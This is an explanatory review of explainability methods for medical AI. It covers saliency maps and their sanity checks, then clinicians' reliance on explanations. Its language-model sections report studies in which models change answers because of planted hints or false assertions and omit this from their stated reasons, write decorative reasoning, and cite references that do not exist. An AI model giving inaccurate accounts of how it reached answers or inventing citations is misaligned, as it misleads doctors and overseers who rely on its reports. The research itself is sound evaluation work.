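If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.8, a cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A cell where they are 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, which is set to zero. Evidence against the diagnosis therefore disappears from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the photograph. That makes sense for a cat next to a dog, but in medicine the evidence against a disease matters too, as the normal findings did in the pathologist's report on the liver biopsy.

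Stretching the map to fit the image also makes it look more precise than it is. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each of the 14 cells in a row covers about 143 pixels, and the smooth contours between them come from interpolation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

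Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ is the amount that neuron j added to neuron k's weighted sum. If neuron k has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, they receive relevances of 4.5, 3 and −1.5, which add up to 6. Since no relevance is lost between layers, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the network's score. Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation to current flowing through a circuit.

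Developers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, which makes the total only approximately right. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies such a rule to microscope images of tissue. It colours pixels red if they support the class and blue if they count against it, so the doctor can see both.

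*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that, for some common networks, a standard version of relevance propagation gives each pixel a relevance equal to its gradient multiplied by its value. A pixel with a value of zero therefore gets no relevance, however much it matters. If the program codes black as zero, the map could leave out the dark, air-filled gap beside a collapsed lung.

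### What a heat map leaves out

Suppose the pneumonia patient's X-ray has a white patch in the lower right lung, and the Grad-CAM map is red over the patch. The doctor learns that features in this area raised the pneumonia score more than features elsewhere did.

The map doesn't show what the network detected in the red area. One network might have responded to fluid in the lung tissue, another to the shadow of a rib, and a third to an electrode on the patient's chest. All three could produce the same red area. The map also doesn't show why the patch indicated pneumonia rather than, for example, a tumour, since the map for "tumour" could be red in the same place. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in one photograph, but those animals were in different places, while two possible diagnoses may concern the same patch.

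In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) left pneumonia out of their comparison of saliency maps because it is a clinical diagnosis and not a radiological one. A radiologist can outline consolidation on an X-ray, but judging whether pneumonia caused it also depends on symptoms such as fever and cough.

### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps at each stage.

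The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces crisp pictures by discarding negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, did too. With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately, but the shape of a photographed bird remained visible because much of it came from the photograph.

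In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in images of handwritten numbers. They also found that an edge detector, which involves no training, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. A crisp outline of the lungs is therefore no evidence that a map explains a diagnosis.

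*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. When a photograph contains only one object, any map may have little else to mark. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified test. Guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different.

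In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the weight test on chest X-rays. A method passed if, after randomisation, a patient's map resembled the original less than the maps of two randomly chosen patients resembled each other. Of eight methods, five failed on X-rays for collapsed lung and two on X-rays for pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments.

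A pass therefore applies only to the images, network and pass mark used in the test. Of the methods that both groups tested, only Grad-CAM passed throughout. The test is also easy to pass, since a program that drew a different meaningless pattern for every set of weights would do so.

### Comparing maps with outlines of the disease

A different test is whether the map marks the diseased area. Arun and colleagues used 10,675 X-rays for collapsed lung, on which experts had outlined the abnormality, and 14,863 for pneumonia, on which they had drawn boxes around it. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of the marked pixels that lie inside the experts' outline or box, and recall is the share of the area inside it that the map marks.

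For comparison, the researchers included a network trained specifically to locate the disease. They also included the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows.

| What marked the area | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline or box, same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
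| Best map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average box did better than seven of the eight map methods. A map can therefore score fairly well by marking the part of the chest where pneumonia usually occurs. XRAI, which marks whole regions, was the only method to beat the average on both tasks, but it failed the weight test on both because its maps didn't depend enough on what the network had learned.

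Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lung ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, while two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.98. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, so the differences aren't necessarily a fault of the maps. But a hospital that updates its software should expect the explanations to change even if the diagnoses stay the same.

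Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the preprint, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the second group's on average, and 76.2% lower for lung lesions. Its overlap was higher than the second group's for consolidation and collapsed areas of lung tissue. It did worst on small or irregular findings, as expected from its 14 × 14 grid.

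Overlap is a strict measure. Even the radiologists' highest average was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart, so the researchers also checked whether the map's brightest point fell inside the outline. On this measure, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse than the radiologists and did not significantly beat them on any finding.

The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match can have several causes. The network may be using something other than the device, and the map may be showing this correctly. Or the network may be using the device and the map may be wrong, in which case a hospital could reject a good network because of a bad explanation. It is also possible that the network is using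 the wrong features and the map is inaccurate. Comparing the map with outlines can't distinguish between these cases.

A map can also score poorly when both the map and the model are sound. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. If a network recognises a pacemaker by its battery alone, the map may leave out the wires, and comparing it with an outline that includes them will lower its overlap score.

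Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained for that task. Such a network can help a radiologist find the abnormality, but it doesn't reveal what the original classifier relied on. To learn that, a developer can cover the area marked by the saliency map and run the classifier again. If the score hardly drops, the map was probably misleading. A large drop is less conclusive, because a grey square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training images and may lower the score for that reason alone.

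### Finding shortcuts

Maps are most useful for finding faults when the network relies on a visible object that has nothing to do with the disease. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a network for recognising melanoma whose predictions were associated with surgical markings on the skin. If a map marks the ink, the developer can remove the ink from the image and see whether the prediction changes. The word "portable" on an X-ray would be just as easy to check.

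Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped them identify a bias in a data set. In their experiments, people without training could also use Guided Grad-CAM to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers.

Other shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. Plass and colleagues list the patient's age, the date a laboratory prepared the slide, where the slide came from and which scanner recorded it. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner produces slightly higher contrast. A network could use the contrast to identify the hospital and predict more disease there. The contrast is higher across the whole image, including the lungs, so the map might mark the lungs and look sensible.

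The experiment with shuffled labels shows that a sensible-looking map proves little. The networks had only memorised random labels and had learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Yet Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake some of the networks' maps for legitimate ones, particularly those from methods that multiply the gradient by the input. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore produce a convincing map too.

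Discovering an unknown shortcut is also harder than confirming a suspected one. Someone who suspects the text in the corner only has to look there, but without that suspicion they would have to spot a faint mark among thousands of maps and realize that it matters. A fair test would be to plant a shortcut in the training images and see whether people who don't know about it can find it using the maps.

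Montavon and colleagues describe a check, used earlier by other researchers, that compares the total relevance inside a box around the object with the total in the rest of the image. A hospital could draw the box around the lungs. If 60% of the relevance for pneumonia lay outside it, developers would have a reason to investigate even if nobody had thought of the text. But the check would miss shortcuts inside the box. For example, a network for collapsed lung might detect the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

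### Newer models and concept-based explanations

Heat maps still have trouble with newer kinds of image data. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, from 2025, tested Grad-CAM on a network that reads three-dimensional scans. A radiologist rated 150 maps, 50 from each of three data sets. Only 37 marked the slice containing the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The paper promotes a different design, built on an imaging foundation model (a large network trained in advance on many images). This design shows how much attention the network gives to each slice. Ratings like these test only whether a map marks the right place, so an attention map would still need the weight test.

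*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2026) adapts two existing methods to explain why a network marked one particular lesion in a scan that contains many. The paper also cites work that used features of saliency maps to increase the share of marked lesions that were real. This suggests that the maps contain information about when the network is wrong, whether or not a doctor could see it.

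None of these maps shows the doctor what the network detected. Concept attribution is meant to show this by scoring how much a human-defined concept, such as the shape of cell nuclei, mattered to the prediction. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it works on a network that has already been trained. To test how much consolidation affects a pneumonia score, researchers typically collect images with and without it, find the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates the two sets, and measure how the score changes along that direction.

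The weight test is also relevant to concept scores. A network with random weights still passes on some information about the image, so a program may find a direction for consolidation even there. A concept score is informative only if it clearly differs from the one a random network gives. Researchers can't directly compare the score with outlines, because it has no location, but they can check whether the direction picks out consolidation on new X-rays that radiologists have read. Concept attribution can also miss unexpected shortcuts, since it scores only the concepts that someone thought to include.

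Researchers can also find sparse features first and name them afterwards. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the imaging model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. People then look at the images in which a feature is strongest and name it. This could reveal a feature that responds to the word "portable", even if no one suspected it existed.

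The name given to a feature is a guess based on examples, and a foundation model may represent many things that a particular diagnosis doesn't use. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on the feature, a developer has to switch the feature off and see whether the prediction changes. As with a heat map, the baseline is a random network. If its features are just as easy to name, then being able to name the trained model's features is no evidence of what that model has learned.

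## Written reasons from language models

A doctor can describe the pneumonia patient to a language model, ask whether to admit the patient, and get an answer with reasons in plain English. The model might recommend admission because the patient is over 65, has high urea and is breathing fast. This looks like the kind of explanation that Gunning and Holzinger and colleagues wanted, since the doctor can read it without technical training and ask about anything unclear.

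A language model can produce both an answer and the reasons for it, but those reasons may misdescribe how it reached the answer. The same can happen when a second network is trained to explain a first.

### How a model produces its reasons

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process produces both the recommendation "admit the patient" and the reason "because the urea is high".

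Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of human writing. Doctors who write about admitting someone with pneumonia often mention urea or breathing rate, so the model learns to do the same. Later training rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program can confirm as correct. Usually, nobody checks at either stage whether the stated reasons match the computation that produced the answer. A model that gives good textbook reasons for a correct diagnosis therefore gets the same reward whether or not the diagnosis depended on them.

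*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other parts did the addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup table. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are partly due to the design of these networks, which process many things at once, while a text has to present them one by one. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from small models.

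### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can write its reasons before the answer or after it. With q for the question, r for the reasons and a for the answer, the two orders are:

- Justification afterwards: the model draws a from p(a | q), then r from p(r | q, a).
- Reasoning first: the model draws r from p(r | q), then a from p(a | q, r).

A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it. Reasoning written first, known as a chain of thought, becomes part of the input from which the model produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't always. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In other experiments, models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler such as dots before answering. Writing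 gives a model more computation, so some of the benefit may have little to do with what the words mean.

The best case for trusting a chain of thought comes from problems that a model can't solve without one. If it has to write down intermediate results to get a drug dose right, those results are part of the computation. But when the model recognises a diagnosis immediately, the text may contribute nothing to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that researchers should test fidelity separately for each task.

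Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or trace, and then a separate response for the user. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that the companies behind the most advanced models withhold the full trace. A doctor therefore usually sees only the response, which the model may write after it has settled on an answer.

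### The hint test

Researchers can test the fidelity of written reasons without looking inside the model:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "a colleague thinks the answer is B".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They count how many of the accompanying texts mention the hint.

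The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, for example B. When GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then answered a new question, they often chose B even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answer and never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into general knowledge and science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training predicted this rate better than model size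 did.

These percentages depend on how researchers decide that a text has mentioned a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. But final answers may mention the hint less often simply because they are usually much shorter than traces and leave out a lot.

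The formula for a fidelity score can also favour a model that is easier to mislead. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds hints to 1,804 medical questions, including false appeals to clinical guidelines. As printed, its fidelity score is the share of all hinted questions on which the model changes its answer and mentions the hint. A model that changes its answer on 10 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 9 of those cases scores 9%. A model that changes 60 answers and mentions the hint in 30 of those cases scores 30%, even though it is misled more often and discloses the hint less reliably.

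### Results on clinical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in 51% of cases. The position of the right answer, which had misled the models of 2023, had almost no effect.

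The researchers also asked each model to list up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weak evidence against the stated reasons, because a diagnosis based on four findings may stay the same when any one of them is removed.

The three models' average accuracy fell slightly after deletions, although Afolabi and colleagues say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. Their claim is misleading because they compared the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that deletions spoiled, and ChatGPT had only about 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones.

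The experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad is closer to what could go wrong in a hospital. They point out that a diagnostic error can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either inventing clinical evidence for a wrong answer or simply asserting that the wrong answer was right. On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the response mentioned the added sentence.

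| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the invented evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. The figures for mentions cover all responses, including those in which the model rejected the misleading sentence. But among responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% to 88% gave the asserted answer, depending on the model. A doctor therefore can't assume that a response with no sign of outside influence was free of it.

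An assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 points when attributed to an authority, but by only 4 points when attributed to the patient.

The traces were much more informative than the responses, with 81% to 98% of the traces mentioning the misleading sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad also gave the texts to another language model and asked it to identify answers that the sentence had corrupted. When told what to look for, it caught 78% of these answers from an open model's trace, with a 5% false alarm rate. It caught at most 32% from the responses.

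### When the text matters but leaves out the cause

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer even when it omits what prompted the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had been given a question with a misleading sentence added and had reached the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still tended towards the wrong answer, the partial trace must have carried the sentence's influence.

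After false evidence, the model reached the wrong answer at least half the time once it had a median of about 35% of the trace. After a bare assertion, it needed about 72%. The written reasoning was therefore part of the cause of the error, although a reader would not have found the real source there. The experiment covers only one small model, and the researchers did not run the same procedure on traces without a misleading sentence, so some of the late shift might happen whenever a model gets close to its conclusion.

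In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details of the question instead of adding hints. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one case, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. They tested 14 models, mostly small. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of edits to severity, negation, age or sex.

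Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A good explanation can also ignore the patient's age if age makes no difference to the answer. A more serious problem is that some explanations, like the one on mountain sickness, described a patient who was no longer in the question. The models also did about as well on these exam questions without written reasoning, which suggests that they didn't need it.

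In all these hint tests, a low rate of mentions of the hint reveals a problem, but a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the text is accurate, as Barez and colleagues note. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate infidelity. A text that omits one influence may still describe the others correctly.

Medical researchers often skip such tests. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found 35 about medicine. In 14 of these, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

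### References a doctor can check

A citation gives the doctor a reason they can check without knowing anything about the network. If the model recommends admission and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and read it. This comes close to meeting the demand by Holzinger and colleagues that text systems give reasons a person can verify. They also asked for high precision, so that the system would support practitioners rather than distract them.

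*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the references given by language models exist and are relevant. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital supplied 50 real dilemmas about their patients, and the study put each one to GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for healthcare. Researchers looked up all 1,344 references in the answers. They found that 78% existed, and they judged 88% of those relevant, meaning that the source matched the text citing it and related to the dilemma. About a third of all the references therefore either did not exist or were not relevant.

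Results varied widely around the average. The researchers could not find 65% of o1's references, but all of OpenEvidence's existed, as did all 411 in the answers that human researchers wrote for comparison. Invented references are therefore avoidable. GPT-4o and o1 are both models from 2024, so their results may not apply to current ones. But relevance is a fairly lenient standard, because a paper can match the sentence that cites it and still offer evidence that is too weak, or from patients too different, to justify the treatment.

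The physicians' satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the references. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine produces, as an explanation. However, the eight rating questions covered matters such as clarity, length and whether the answer saved time, and none concerned references, so a physician could have answered them all without opening a source.

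Several of the researchers work for the study's sponsor. MedINT, a company that took part, sells a platform for checking sources. Its press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), claims that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness", but the paper states that the study did not evaluate clinical accuracy.

### What checking establishes

Suppose the doctor confirms that the cited guideline recommends admission for patients with these findings, and that the findings are in the patient's record. The doctor now has a good reason to admit the patient, and that reason would be just as good if the model had picked its recommendation at random.

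Checking a guideline that the model cites reveals little about how the model reached its recommendation. The model may have based the recommendation on a phrase in an old note and added the guideline afterwards because it fitted. This makes no difference to the patient whose case the doctor has checked, but it could matter to the next patient, whose notes may contain the same phrase by mistake. A verified reference meets the demand for verifiable reasons that Holzinger and colleagues made in 2017, but not their demand that a doctor be able to retrace the machine's decision.

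Checking references also covers only what the model included. If an error in the notes steers the model towards the wrong diagnosis, it may cite three real and relevant papers about that diagnosis and omit the blood test that counts against it. Every reference would pass the check, so to catch the error the doctor has to go back to the patient's record and consider what else could explain the findings. That takes time, and so does checking the references, because OpenEvidence gave about 11 per answer.

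When a system retrieves documents before it answers, a hospital can test their influence directly. It can remove the guideline, or replace it with one that recommends the opposite, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does not, the system probably cited the guideline without relying on it. But a change is not always reassuring, because a system that follows whatever document it receives will also follow a wrong one, as all three models often did with the invented evidence.

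## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A doctor who sees the reasons behind a predicted 30% risk of death may decide differently from one who sees only the number. Researchers test whether the decision is better by giving clinicians cases with known answers and varying what appears on the screen.

### What an experiment has to compare

A full comparison tests clinicians under three conditions: alone, with the system's advice, and with both the advice and an explanation. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also have to separate cases where the advice is right from cases where it is wrong. The table gives invented figures for the share of correct decisions about admitting patients.

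| Condition | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong | Overall, if the advice is right in 80% of cases | Overall, if it is right in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| With advice | 90% | 50% | 82% | 74% |
| With advice and explanation | 95% | 35% | 83% | 71% |

Without explanations, doctors decide correctly 90% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the advice is right in 80% of cases, they decide correctly 82% of the time overall. Explanations raise the first rate to 95% but lower the second to 35%, so overall accuracy rises to 83% while over-reliance also increases. For every 1,000 patients, explanations prevent 40 errors when the advice is right and add 30 when it is wrong.

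Suppose the hospital uses the system for a group of patients on whom it is right only 60% of the time. Explanations now lower the total from 74% to 71%, and the doctors would do best with no advice. The 5-point gain when the advice is right and the 15-point loss when it is wrong cancel out when 5p = 15(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with right advice, so explanations do harm whenever p is below 75%. Explanations can therefore look useful in an experiment with very accurate advice but do harm in a hospital with a weaker system. These totals also count all errors equally, although sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than an unnecessary admission.

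The explanations in this example only make doctors more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it is good. Explanations that helped doctors tell good advice from bad would raise the figures in both of the first two columns.

The condition without advice matters because clinicians also make mistakes on their own. In the example, doctors with wrong advice get 50% of cases wrong, but they would have got 30% wrong without any advice. A study that counts every agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance therefore attributes some of the doctors' own errors to the system.

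Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, every X-ray came with correct advice, so physicians could only gain by following it. They were most accurate when the advice came from an AI and included an annotation on the image.

### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong AI advice in a randomised study of 457 clinicians (*JAMA*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).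 Explanations accompanied the predictions for 226 clinicians but not for the other 231. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

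The biased predictions caused the loss of 11.3 points, and the explanations failed to prevent it. This weakens the hope that explanations will let clinicians notice a biased model. It also doesn't fit the lesson from DARPA's user studies that explanations help most when the system is wrong. The gain of 4.4 points isn't evidence for explanations either, because it is the difference between the clinicians' baseline and their performance with both predictions and explanations. The predictions alone may account for much of it.

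On these figures, clinicians would lose more than they gained if the biased model made over about 28% of the predictions. This is a rough estimate, since a real model's bias may be milder or affect fewer patients. The clinicians also worked from written cases and couldn't examine the patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic test, in which physicians examined a mannequin, talked to an experimenter playing a nurse, and prescribed treatment for six simulated patients with sepsis.

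Researchers can also produce wrong advice by altering a working system's output. In a mammography experiment, they shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the six breast radiologists taking part. The altered ratings were wrong but still believable. The radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with the AI's ratings, and then with ratings and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the AI could mislead the radiologists and make the error more persuasive. The experiment had only two radiologists at each of three levels of experience, so it provides little evidence about whether experience protects against this. Its result resembles that of the lung-nodule study mentioned earlier, in which explanations also did harm when the model was wrong.

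### What the explanation adds to the advice

AI advice often helps clinicians even when the explanation adds nothing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction added 5.2 points, and the map added a further 0.8, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the map, because with 875 readings per condition, the difference has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points.

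Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis also found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Its AI was designed to explain its diagnoses as a dermatologist would, by naming the features it found and marking where they were. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the study's data, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles to train the AI to recognise the features they look for. The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 80%.

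The experiment had three phases, in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images each time:

1. They diagnosed each image without help and stated their confidence.
2. They saw the AI's diagnosis, along with its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of melanomas and of moles that it classifies correctly).
3. They saw the same information again, now with the AI's explanations.

The preprint *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that adding explanations to the AI's advice did not make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate, but did increase their confidence in those diagnoses and their trust in the system. If confidence rises without accuracy, clinicians also become surer of some wrong diagnoses, and a doctor who is sure that a melanoma is a mole has less reason to order a biopsy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like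 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports a gain in accuracy, so it remains unclear whether explanations improve diagnoses even with this type of system.

A study of brain scans gives a more favourable result. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 people from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the image. The annotations reduced under-reliance (the rejection of correct advice) and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

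*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced physicians and trainees, and the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The 1.84 figure doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it compares annotated advice with no AI. It also leaves out the scans with wrong advice, where annotations could do harm.

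Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance, but this result depends partly on how accurate the advice was. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A doctor who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and accepted 40% of the wrong ones would make 6 errors of under-reliance and 4 of over-reliance. If only 30 of the 50 predictions were correct, then at the same rates the doctor would make 4.5 errors of under-reliance and 8 of over-reliance.

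Annotations may have helped here because they directed readers to something they could check themselves. A small bleed is easy to miss on a scan, but once an annotation marks the place, a radiologist can judge whether there is a bleed. A mole is already easy to see in a close-up photograph, so marking it adds less.

Something similar may explain the results of a study of chest X-rays published in *Radiology* in 2024. According to the RSNA, which publishes the journal, physicians first read each X-ray alone and then saw simulated AI advice with an explanation that either highlighted areas of the X-ray or showed similar images from past cases. Euronews (2024) reports that when the advice was correct, highlighting saved time and raised physicians' accuracy to 92.8%. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, add that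 highlighting made radiologists more receptive to the advice, mostly without their noticing. If radiologists don't notice this effect, they can't easily correct for it when the advice is wrong.

### Experts, beginners and written explanations

Explanations may affect experts and beginners differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public judged whether moles were cancerous, while the physicians listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions. Participants saw the AI's prediction with either its confidence or one of three additions: similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

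HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Every type of explanation made the public more accurate, largely because people deferred to the AI. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Xu, quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, warned that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

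An earlier experiment by Gaube's group, cited by Kraft and colleagues, found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. This is compatible with Xu's warning if beginners tend to follow explained advice more readily, because they will then gain most from correct advice but also lose most from wrong advice. When the advice is nearly always right, explanations will appear to help beginners most, even though beginners are also the most exposed to its rare errors.

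In the dermatology experiments, the written explanations were especially persuasive compared with the other two additions. They increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, perhaps because generic reasons give a reader less to find fault with. A reader can challenge "the irregular border suggests melanoma" if the border is smooth, but "several features of this lesion are concerning" is hard to disprove.

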